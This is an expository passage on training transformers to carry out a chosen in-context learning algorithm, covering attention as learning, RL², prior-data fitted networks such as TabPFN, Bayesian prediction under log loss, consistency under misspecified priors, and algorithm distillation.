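# Training transformers to carry out a chosen learning algorithm in context

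## Background: a learning algorithm inside a fixed network

A neural network normally learns by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors, and the weights usually stay fixed afterward. A transformer, the kind of network behind current large language models, can still get better at a task after training, because its input can hold information about the task. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give the example of a prompt that pairs the French words *maison* and *chat* with their English translations and then ends on *chien*. The model continues with *dog*, although only the two pairs indicate that the task is translation.

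In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions or actions as its input grows, with its weights unchanged. The examples, observations or past rewards in that input make up the context. In-context learning can emerge from training on ordinary text, but researchers can also train for it directly. In meta-training, they train a network on many tasks so that it learns a new task from its context. Each task is one learning problem, such as predicting a function or finding a fixed goal in a maze. The tasks and their data are drawn from the meta-training distribution.

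A deployed model keeps receiving new information, such as a user's corrections, retrieved documents or the outcomes of its own actions, and its weights fix in advance how its output will change in response. In an ordinary language model, nobody chose that rule. If developers could choose it, for instance by specifying a particular statistical estimator, they could work out before release how the model would respond to a given body of evidence. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that adjust to their circumstances, describes all such models as a map from a context $c$ to parameters $\theta(c)$, followed by a prediction $f(x;\theta(c))$. In older statistical methods, the analyst writes down how $\theta$ depends on $c$, say by letting a coefficient vary smoothly with a patient's age, and anyone can inspect the result. In a transformer the dependence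 is implicit, which makes it harder to constrain or audit.

### How attention turns examples into a prediction

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or data point, and passes them through a stack of layers. Information moves between positions through an operation named attention. In the notation of Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, slightly simplified, one attention unit at position $i$ computes

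$$b_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W^V h_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W^Q h_i)^\top (W^K h_j)\big).$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and the three matrices $W$ are weights. The product inside the brackets scores how well position $i$ matches position $j$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output is the average of the earlier positions' contents, weighted by those shares. The matrices stay the same for every input, but the shares depend on the context.

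This can amount to learning. Suppose, for example, that each earlier vector holds an input $x_j$ together with its correct answer $y_j$, and the last vector holds a new input $x'$. If $W^Q$ and $W^K$ compare inputs and $W^V$ reads out answers, the unit outputs an average of past answers, weighted towards the examples that most resemble $x'$. This is a soft version of nearest-neighbour prediction, and it works on datasets that were not used in training. Stacked layers can do more. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can carry out one step of gradient descent (the usual method for fitting a model by small corrections) on a linear model. The fitted model is then stored in the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes for one input, and the weights do not change.

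Seen from outside, the whole computation is a single function. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, write it as

$$\big(\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N},\;x'\big)\;\mapsto\;y',$$

from a dataset $D$ of $N$ examples and a query $x'$ to a prediction $y'$. A network that ignored $D$ and answered from memory would fit the same notation, so Kirsch and colleagues add a condition. The function counts as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as $D$ grows.

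Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer that meets this condition. Each prompt used a new random linear function of 20 inputs. On functions absent from training, the transformer's squared error, scaled so that always guessing zero scores 1, fell to 0.02 after 20 examples and to 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method for this problem, reaches zero error after 20 examples, because 20 noiseless examples determine the 20 coefficients. Retrieving a similar function from training would not explain the transformer's accuracy, since Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training functions would leave an error of about 0.2.

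The condition concerns how much a model improves, not how well it does overall. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the two separately. On a set of school mathematics problems, a "looped" model, which runs its input through the same layers repeatedly, beat a standard model at every number of worked examples in the prompt. The standard model had nearly caught up with eight examples, so it gained more from the later examples despite being less accurate.

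### The outer loop and the inner loop

Meta-training puts one learning process inside another. In the outer loop, gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ across tasks. The inner loop is whatever the network does with the context of one task while $\theta$ stands still. Kirsch and colleagues minimise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim p(D)}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},x_j),\,y_j\big)\Big],$$

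where $p(D)$ is the meta-training distribution, $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction. To compute it, they draw a dataset and ask for a prediction on the first input with no examples in view. They then ask for the second with one solved example in view, the third with two, and so on to the end. The errors add up, the outer loop shifts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the total, and the next dataset comes in.

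Summing over $j$ makes this a training signal for learning. A network that needs thirty examples to learn a task has a higher total loss than one that needs ten, so the outer loop favours faster learning. At test time only $f_\theta$ runs, with no loss or gradient, so any further adaptation has to take place in the activations.

### From "learning how to learn" to few-shot prompts

This ambition predates the transformer. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, so a system should also learn its methods of learning. He proposed letting simple initial strategies operate on themselves under evolutionary pressure. He reported that his experiments showed no concrete case of this, and he thought the computers of the day were too weak for it.

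*Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) replaced evolution with gradient descent, which can handle far more adjustable parameters. The inner learner was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. At step $j$ the network received the input $x_j$ and the correct answer to the *previous* input, $y_{j-1}$, and had to produce $y_j$. Because each answer arrived one step late, the network could use it to assess its last prediction but could not copy it. Each sequence came from a different function. After meta-training, the error jumped whenever a new function began and dropped again within a few examples. One network with 5,373 weights could approximate any quadratic function in the test family after about 35 examples.

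Hochreiter and colleagues also found that they could influence the kind of learner they got by changing the number of examples per function. With more examples, errors on the first few contributed less to the total error, and the outer loop produced slower but more exact learners. They wanted a fast learner for the quadratic functions, so they started with 100 examples per function before moving to 1,000.

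Reinforcement learning followed in 2016, and large language models in 2020, when Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained the model to predict the next piece of text, without assembling a collection of tasks, and pointed out that ordinary text sometimes repeats a small task within one passage. They called the inner loop of this process "in-context learning", and *When Context Sticks* (2026) still explains the idea in their terms. To test it, they placed solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the model's input before a new question, which is called few-shot prompting. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

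The model had most of that accuracy before it saw the first example. It may have gained the further seven points by learning something from the examples, or by using them to work out which familiar kind of problem it faced, which is called task identification. Brown and colleagues meant their term to cover both.

### Specifying the rule, and the case of RL²

Nobody programs the inner loop directly, so designers have to shape it through the outer loop. They can choose the training tasks, as with prior-data fitted networks, which train on synthetic datasets, and MetaICL, which trains on existing language tasks. They can train the model to imitate the recorded behaviour of an existing learning method, called the teacher algorithm, as in algorithm distillation. Or they can reward performance over the model's whole lifetime on a task and let the outer loop find the way of learning that yields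 the most reward.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network to maximise lifetime reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. *RL²* is named for its two reinforcement learning algorithms. A standard, slow one trains the network, which then acts as a second, fast one. Each task is an environment with fixed rules, and the agent spends several episodes in it, which together form a trial. At each step the network receives its observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag for the end of an episode. Its hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial brings a new environment.

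The outer loop maximises reward summed over the trial, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still raise the total if it uncovers something useful for later episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the need to explore is implicit in this objective. In small random mazes, the agent's successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, when it could head for a target it had already found. In some runs, however, it searched the maze all over again.

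Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown odds. They compared it with the Gittins index, a method that is provably optimal in a closely related setting. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the two performed about equally, with RL² earning 6.7 units of reward and the Gittins index 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same architecture matched the Gittins score when trained to copy that method's choices, so the shortfall came from the outer loop rather than from a limit on what the network could represent.

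*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that if meta-training reaches its optimum, RL² mimics the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward given the distribution of tasks. The reward objective therefore specifies this policy, but real training may not reach it.

The outer loop can produce a learning algorithm that looks quite unlike its own. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an agent on a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls. One arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid at most 1, but its exact payout revealed which arm was worth 5. The trained agent pulled the informative arm first, at an immediate loss, and then pulled the arm worth 5 every time. Wang and colleagues also ran two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, which could not use the link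 between the arms.

### The learned rule and the internal procedure

The learned rule is the map from context to prediction or action that the trained weights implement. The internal procedure is the series of steps by which the network computes that map. Different procedures can compute the same rule, so a description of what an agent does leaves open how its network does it. In ridge regression, a variant of least squares that penalises large coefficients, a program can solve for all the coefficients at once or revise its solution one example at a time, and the predictions are identical either way.

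Akyürek and colleagues measure agreement between two rules $\mathcal{A}_1$ and $\mathcal{A}_2$ by their squared prediction difference,

$$\mathrm{SPD}(\mathcal{A}_1,\mathcal{A}_2)=\mathbb{E}_{D,\,x'}\big[(\mathcal{A}_1(D)(x')-\mathcal{A}_2(D)(x'))^2\big],$$

in which $\mathcal{A}(D)(x')$ is the prediction for $x'$ after seeing the dataset $D$. The formula looks only at outputs, so the two ways of doing ridge regression score zero. It is also an average over one chosen distribution of datasets, and two rules that agree there may part ways on others.

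Wang and colleagues tested their agent on a two-stage choice task from neuroscience. A first choice usually leads to one of two second-stage states and occasionally to the other, and one of those states gives rewards far more often. When a rare transition leads to a reward, a learner that merely repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again, while a learner that plans with a model of the transitions will switch. The agent switched, although the algorithm that had trained its weights involved no planning. Neuroscientists conventionally take this pattern as a sign of planning, but Wang and colleagues cautioned that other interpretations were possible. The experiment establishes part of the rule the agent learned but doesn't determine which procedure it uses.

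To predict how a model will update, a developer needs to know the rule it follows in the contexts it will actually meet. Tests can reveal that rule in the contexts someone thought to try. Knowing the model's internal procedure would help with the others, because the same steps also produce the predictions nobody has checked.

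## Specifying the rule by choosing the tasks

A designer who wants a network to update in a particular way can start by choosing the tasks it trains on. For one common training objective, a short calculation gives the rule an ideal network would learn from any chosen distribution of tasks. After training, the designer can measure how far the network departs from that rule.

### Why log loss leads to Bayesian prediction

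Suppose each task $\tau$ comes from the meta-training distribution $p(\tau)$ and generates a dataset $D$, a new input $x'$ and its outcome $y'$. The network reads $D$ and $x'$ and gives each possible outcome a probability $q_\theta(y'\mid x',D)$. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. The outer loop minimises the average

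$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(D,x',y')\sim\tau}\big[-\log q_\theta(y'\mid x',D)\big].$$

The network never sees $\tau$. Many different tasks can produce the same context, and the network has to give the same answer for all of them. Now gather every training case that shares one particular $D$ and $x'$. Within that group the outcomes occur with frequencies

$$p(y'\mid x',D)=\int p(y'\mid x',\tau)\,p(\tau\mid D)\,d\tau .$$

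By Bayes' rule, the weight $p(\tau\mid D)$ is proportional to $p(\tau)\,p(D\mid\tau)$: how common the task is in training, multiplied by how probable it makes the data. The resulting average is the posterior predictive distribution. The expected log loss within the group is

$$-\sum_{y'}p\log q_\theta=\underbrace{-\sum_{y'}p\log p}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_{y'}p\log\frac{p}{q_\theta}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)} .$$

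The entropy is the loss that remains even for a predictor that knows $p$ exactly. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from using $q_\theta$ in place of $p$. Averaging over all contexts gives

$$L(\theta)=C+\mathbb{E}_{x',D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x',D)\,\big\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x',D)\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ does not depend on the weights. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a network that outputs the posterior predictive distribution. Bayesian statisticians call $p(\tau)$ the prior, so in choosing the tasks the designer chooses a prior, and the designed rule is Bayesian prediction under it.

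Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave this account of networks that adapt through their memory. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, used the same result to build a practical method for transformers. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, proved that the minimiser is unique except on contexts with probability zero in training.

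A network that predicts a single number under squared error has a similar target. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split its expected error into a "Bayes gap", the squared distance from the Bayesian average prediction, and a "posterior variance", the uncertainty about the task that no predictor can remove. They studied a simplified transformer whose attention gives every example equal weight. After training on $N$ prompts of $n$ examples each, its Bayes gap is at most of the order

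$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{nN}+\frac{1}{N},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the number of features the network learns, $d$ is the dimension of the examples and $\alpha$ describes the smoothness of the target. More features bring the best available network closer to the Bayesian rule, but they also take more training data to fit. Wakayama and Suzuki also considered training on a mixture of task families, such as linear functions and polynomials. Uncertainty about the family falls exponentially as examples arrive, and after that the error depends on how hard the family itself is to learn.

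### A coin with unknown bias

For a worked example, let each task be a coin whose probability of heads $b$ the designer draws uniformly between 0 and 1. The context is a record of $n$ flips, $h$ of them heads. A coin with bias $b$ produces that record with probability $b^h(1-b)^{n-h}$. All biases are equally common in training, so the posterior is proportional to the same expression, and the probability of heads on the next flip is

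$$\frac{\int_0^1 b^{h+1}(1-b)^{n-h}\,db}{\int_0^1 b^{h}(1-b)^{n-h}\,db}=\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

After 90 heads in 100 flips, the trained network should give heads a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89. Before any flips it should give 1/2, and after a single head 2/3. A network that output the raw share of heads would give heads a probability of 1 after one flip that landed heads, and its loss would be infinite if the second landed tails.

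The KL term also measures how much the expected loss rises when the network gets the rule slightly wrong. If the network output 0.80 after those 100 flips, its expected loss would rise by about 0.03 (in natural logarithms). If it output 0.90, the raw frequency, the loss would rise by only about 0.0003. Training corrects the second error much more weakly, so a real network may well keep it.

A different set of coins produces a different rule. If the designer draws the biases from Beta(50, 50), which clusters them around one half, the ideal prediction becomes $(h+50)/(n+100)$. The same 90 heads in 100 flips now give 0.70, although neither the architecture nor the loss has changed. A prior can also exclude some biases, in which case the ideal predictor assigns them zero probability after any run of flips.

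### Prior-data fitted networks

Few real problems have a posterior predictive distribution as easy to write down as the coin's. The method from *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* gets around this by training a transformer, the prior-data fitted network (PFN), to approximate the distribution from samples. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the training loop:

1. Draw a hidden description $\xi$ of a data-generating process from the prior. In one version $\xi$ is the set of weights of a small random neural network.
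2. Use $\xi$ to generate a synthetic dataset of inputs and outcomes.
3. Hide some of the outcomes and have the transformer predict them from the remaining rows.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to reduce the log loss, then start again with a new $\xi$.

After training, the user places a real dataset in the context, together with query rows whose outcomes are unknown. The network returns a probability distribution for each query row in a single pass. In the original architecture, the rows with known outcomes attend to one another, and each query row attends only to them, so one query cannot influence the prediction for another. For numerical outcomes, the network divides the range into bins and assigns a probability to each.

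The standard alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), samples values of $\xi$ roughly in proportion to their posterior probability and averages their predictions. It has to start afresh on every dataset, and it needs a formula for the probability of the data under each $\xi$. A PFN needs only a program that can generate samples. Müller and colleagues report that PFNs made Bayesian predictions over 200 times faster than earlier methods on small datasets, and over 10,000 times faster when extrapolating the learning curves of machine-learning models. However, a PFN gives the user only a prediction, without showing which values of $\xi$ might explain the data.

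Müller and colleagues call this a "declarative" way to define an algorithm. The designer of a PFN describes the datasets it should handle and lets training determine the steps, whereas the inventors of the random forest, a popular method for tables, wrote the steps themselves. If real tables have missing values or skewed noise, the designer adds them to the synthetic training tables.

Luo (2026) tested how directly the choice of training tasks affects what a network learns, using *SelectPFN*, a PFN that estimates which of many input variables affect an outcome. Some variables matter only in combination with another, as when a drug works only in carriers of a certain gene. When the prior gave no explicit weight to structures consisting only of such interactions, the network detected 6% of these variables. With that weight added, it detected 36%, and a larger network detected 52%. As Luo increased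 this weight alone, detection rose steadily and the rate of false selections stayed the same.

In Luo's theory, a variable with a lower prior weight takes more evidence to detect. The evidence for variable $j$ is measured by $n\kappa_j^2/\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of rows, $\kappa_j$ is the strength of the variable's signal and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The amount the ideal predictor needs grows roughly as $(2/\lambda_j)\log(1/\omega)$, where $\omega$ is the share of the prior that goes to structures in which the variable can play its true role, and $\lambda_j$, which is at most 1, measures efficiency. Because of the logarithm, halving $\omega$ adds only a fixed amount to the evidence required. A designer can therefore make a pattern rare in training without making it undetectable, as long as users have enough data.

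### TabPFN

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Hollmann and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and published a second version in *Nature* in 2025. Its prior consists of structural causal models, graphs in which each node computes its value from the nodes that feed into it. In TabPFN, a node takes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and adds noise. To make a synthetic table, the generator draws a random graph and sends fresh noise through it once per row. Some randomly chosen nodes become the input columns and another becomes the target. The generator can also group a node's values into categories. Most nodes stay hidden, just as most causes of a real table's entries are missing from the table.

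*TabClustPFN* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabPFN trained on about 130 million such datasets. Müller and colleagues, several of whom developed TabPFN, report that the 2025 version consistently outperformed established methods such as XGBoost on tables of up to 10,000 rows. It did better in 5 seconds than any competing method after 4 hours of tuning.

Later versions handle much larger tables. The limits below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which now develops the models.

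| Model | Rows | Input columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million (classification), 11 million (regression) |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million, 10 million |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million, 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 (2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million (both) |

In Prior Labs' own tests, models from the September 2026 family rank first on seven benchmarks. On TabArena, a set of 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 scored 84 Elo points above the competing model TabFM and took a tenth of the time. (Elo is a rating computed from pairwise wins, as in chess.) The models do less well when the rows to be predicted differ systematically from the rows in the context, for example because they come from a new hospital or a later year. On the full BeyondArena benchmark, which includes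 such cases, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on grouped, time-ordered and very large tables. When Prior Labs left out tables of more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks.

For the new version, Prior Labs tuned the synthetic prior towards grouped data, tables with many columns, and columns with many categories. It also doubled the network's width and changed how the network encodes each cell, so the benchmark gains do not show how much the prior contributed.

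### How close trained networks come to the Bayesian rule

Good benchmark scores do not show that TabPFN follows its designed rule. Nobody can compute that rule exactly, because there are too many possible graphs and the hidden nodes leave no usable formula for the probability of a table. The 2021 paper compared PFNs with exact or sampled Bayesian predictions, but on low-dimensional problems and small datasets. Hülskamp and colleagues also found that the paper's released code covers only part of the experiments and contains what they considered inconsistencies. They therefore set out to measure again how closely PFNs match Bayesian predictions, this time in a more realistic setting.

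They first separated the possible sources of error. Let $\Pi$ be the prior, $\Pi'$ the distribution of tasks in actual use, and $q$ the trained network. The excess loss over an oracle that knows each true task is

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{P}}_{\text{coverage}}+\lambda\Big[\underbrace{\mathcal{A}}_{\text{amortisation}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{C}}_{\text{context}}+\underbrace{\Gamma}_{\text{transport}}\Big]+(1-\lambda)\underbrace{\mathcal{O}}_{\text{off-support}},$$

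where $\lambda$ is the share of real cases that the prior could have generated. The amortisation error $\mathcal{A}$ is the expected KL divergence from the derivation above, and so it measures the gap between the learned rule and the designed one. The context error $\mathcal{C}$ is what even an exact Bayesian loses by having limited data. Coverage error arises when no task in the prior matches the real one, and transport error when users bring more of the tasks the network handles badly. The off-support term covers cases with no counterpart in training, and it can be negative if the network happens to generalise well there. Training works directly on $\mathcal{A}$ alone.

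To measure $\mathcal{A}$, Hülskamp and colleagues needed a prior that was realistic but still allowed a Bayesian reference. They produced the input columns with the generator from TabICL, an open-source relative of TabPFN, and took the labels from a random neural network with two hidden layers and four inputs. They also ran a simpler version with normally distributed inputs. For each version they trained networks on 50,000 batches of 64 tables. They computed the reference by MCMC, using 24 separate chains per task, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. They compared the trained networks with this reference on 512 new tasks for each size of labelling network, with between 4 and 4,096 rows in the context.

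On average, the network performed almost as well as the reference. The remaining error was unevenly spread across inputs. In the simpler version, a tenth of the inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total divergence with 64 rows in the context, and over 80% with 1,024 rows or more. These inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes.

With more data, the network's error also grew relative to the reference's own sampling error. The network's divergence was 1.7 times that of a single MCMC chain with 64 rows and 5.5 times with 4,096 rows. For a network that had trained mostly on small tables, the ratios were 3 and 11. With 4,096 rows, even the better network gave a probability outside the range of all 24 chains for over a third of the inputs.

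A standard calibration check would have missed this, because the network's errors on individual inputs largely cancelled out. Among all the cases to which a well-calibrated model assigns 70%, about 70% turn out positive, and both the network and the reference were very close to perfectly calibrated. A developer therefore can't rely on good calibration to predict how a model will respond to one particular body of evidence.

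There is no reference posterior predictive distribution for the full TabICL prior, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks on separate samples from the prior and compared them with each other. If the networks had all reached the posterior predictive distribution, they would agree. On real datasets, two small TabICL networks chose different classes for 9.1% of test rows after about 10,000 training datasets, and much more training data lowered this only to 7.6%. Over the same range, the error due to limited training data fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of datasets, as theory predicts. Larger networks helped a little. Averaging the predictions of four to eight networks improved the log score by 1.7–3.1% on contexts within the training range.

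Agreement is limited evidence, since networks can share an error. Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that the persistent disagreements occur on inputs that are rare under the prior and so contribute almost nothing to the training loss. The coin example shows the same weakness on a small scale, since answering 0.90 instead of 0.89 barely increases the loss.

Another check needs no reference and only one model. Suppose the order of the observations carries no information, as with coin flips. A Bayesian predictor's current forecast must then equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probabilities it gives to the next outcome:

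$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{n+1}\sim q(\cdot\mid D_n)}\big[q(y_{n+2}=y\mid D_n,y_{n+1})\big]=q(y_{n+1}=y\mid D_n).$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. After 90 heads in 100 flips, the ideal forecast of heads is 91/102. Another head would raise it to 92/103 and a tail would lower it to 91/103, and

$$\frac{91}{102}\cdot\frac{92}{103}+\frac{11}{102}\cdot\frac{91}{103}=\frac{91}{102}.$$

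A model fails the test if, for example, its forecast drifts towards heads just because the record has grown longer. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the test to large language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found violations. Tests of this kind are especially useful for ordinary language models, which have no known prior to compare with. A failure rules out exact Bayesian updating under every prior that ignores order, but a model can pass without updating in this way. For example, a rule that always moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest flip passes, even though its forecast depends on the order of the flips.

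### When data do not override the prior

Designers often worry less about the choice of prior because they expect data to correct it, as happens in the coin example. The uniform prior there has the same effect as one extra head and one extra tail, which hardly matter after a thousand flips. But the log-loss result does not imply that data will correct the prior in general, because it concerns an average over tasks. A user is predicting one fixed process and wants the predictions to approach the truth as the data grow, a property called consistency. Luo shows that good average performance in training does not guarantee consistency for any particular true process.

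In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) examined the question for PFNs by setting aside the Bayesian interpretation and treating the trained network as a fixed function of the dataset. Its error then has two parts. The variance, which comes from random sampling, disappears if each row's influence shrinks as the table grows. Attention tends to ensure this, because each row's share of the average shrinks. The bias disappears only if the prediction comes to depend on rows close to the query, which the standard architecture does not guarantee. Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, conclude that a PFN's behaviour depends on how well its prior fits the problem, and that users have to test this empirically.

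Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, found a case in which the prior's influence can persist however much data arrives. They studied average treatment effects, such as the effect of radiotherapy on tumour size. If doctors give radiotherapy more often to patients with advanced disease, simply comparing treated and untreated patients is misleading. The analyst has to adjust for this confounding using the recorded patient characteristics $x$. One approach is to predict each patient's outcome with treatment, $\mu_1(x)$, and without it, $\mu_0(x)$, and average the differences.

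The synthetic datasets that train a PFN may contain very little confounding of this kind. The implicit prior then favours processes in which treatment is almost unrelated to the patient's condition, and the network's estimate of the effect can stay biased even as the number of patients grows. Melnychuk and colleagues call this prior-induced confounding bias and show that existing PFNs are prone to it. Statisticians already knew of a similar problem in other flexible Bayesian models.

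Their remedy adapts a correction from classical statistics,

$$\hat\psi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\mu_1(x_i)-\mu_0(x_i)+\frac{a_i-\pi(x_i)}{\pi(x_i)\,(1-\pi(x_i))}\big(y_i-\mu_{a_i}(x_i)\big)\right],$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, $y_i$ is the observed outcome, and $\pi(x_i)$ is the estimated probability that a patient like this one receives treatment. The last term takes the model's actual errors and gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. If the outcome predictions are slightly off in a way that tracks who gets treated, this term largely cancels the resulting bias.

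Melnychuk and colleagues apply the correction to a whole distribution of possible effects. This requires a distribution over outcome functions, but a PFN only gives a separate distribution for each query, and different distributions over functions can produce the same set of predictions. They recover a set of plausible functions by repeatedly simulating further observations from the predictions and updating on them, which relies on the martingale property. In their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, the corrected estimates matched the classical ones as samples grew. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) extends the analysis to other quantities, including the average of an outcome that is missing for some people, where a prior that gives more weight to little selection causes the same problem.

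The correction adjusts the network's output and leaves its weights unchanged. Luo similarly protects SelectPFN by adding a decoy for every input variable and accepting a variable only if the network rates it sufficiently above its decoy. If the decoys imitate the real variables closely enough, this limits the expected share of false selections, whatever rule the network has learned. In both cases, the guarantee comes from a step that a statistician specified explicitly.

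### The broadest prior

If a narrow prior causes trouble, a designer might try to include every pattern that a computer could generate. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s. Take a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits. A particular program of $\ell(p)$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so a sequence $x$ has the prior weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

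The predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Sequences with short programs get most of the weight, but every computable pattern gets some. If some program of $\ell$ bits generates the data, then $M(x)\ge 2^{-\ell}$, so the predictor's total log loss over the sequence is at most $\ell$ bits, which is very small per symbol when the sequence is long. Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever produce more output.

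Sampling from an approximation to this prior is much easier, and meta-training requires only samples. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them with limits on time and memory, and trained transformers and other networks to predict the output. They also used simpler sources for which the optimal predictor is computable. Larger networks generally predicted better, and training on program output also helped on other kinds of sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that such data can push networks towards universal prediction strategies. They could not measure how far the networks were from Solomonoff's predictor, because it is uncomputable.

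Such a broad prior makes the problem of rare cases much worse. TabPFN was trained on 130 million datasets, or about $2^{27}$. A run of that size would include a particular 27-bit program about once and almost certainly miss a particular 60-bit one. The exact predictor would lose at most 60 bits in total on the sequence the longer program produces. The trained network has no such bound, and its forecasts on that sequence depend on how it generalises from the shorter programs in its training data.

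## Imitating a teacher: algorithm distillation

Choosing the training tasks determines the transformer's learning algorithm only indirectly, through a prior. A designer who already has an algorithm in mind can instead run it, record what it does, and train a transformer to reproduce the record. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this for reinforcement learning. The transformer that imitates the teacher algorithm is usually called the student.

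### Recording the teacher

As an agent learns a task, it leaves a learning history $h_t=(o_0,a_0,r_0,\dots,o_t,a_t,r_t)$ of observations, actions and rewards. Laskin and colleagues treat a learning algorithm as a map from a long history and a new observation to probabilities for the next action. A transformer can represent a map of this kind, so they train one on the teacher's histories:

1. Draw a task and run the teacher on it from scratch until it has learned the task.
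2. Save the whole history, including the clumsy early episodes, and repeat for many tasks.
3. Cut a random stretch of several episodes out of a history, and train the transformer to predict each action in it from everything that came before.
4. On a new task, start with an empty context, let the transformer act, and append each observation, action and reward. When the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

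The loss over $N$ histories of length $T$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\,\big|\,h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the transformer's distribution over actions. Rewards appear in the input, but the loss contains no term for earning them. Improvement has to come from the data. Suppose a stretch opens with an episode in which the teacher stumbles on the goal at step 18, and in the next episode it gets there at step 14. In the third it will probably do a little better again. A student that simply copied the policy of the second episode would give the better moves too little probability, and its loss would be higher than necessary. To predict well, it has to work out from the context how good the current policy is and what the teacher would change next.

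At test time, the context contains the student's own episodes. Each new episode is added to the context, so if the student acts slightly better than it did in the earlier ones, its next predictions build on that improvement.

### Hidden goals

Laskin and colleagues chose environments in which an agent can discover its task only by trial and error. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid for 20 steps, knows its own coordinates and gets a reward only at an invisible goal. In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 81² = 6,561 possible tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training. In Watermaze, the agent receives only images and must find a submerged platform that can be anywhere in a three-dimensional pool.

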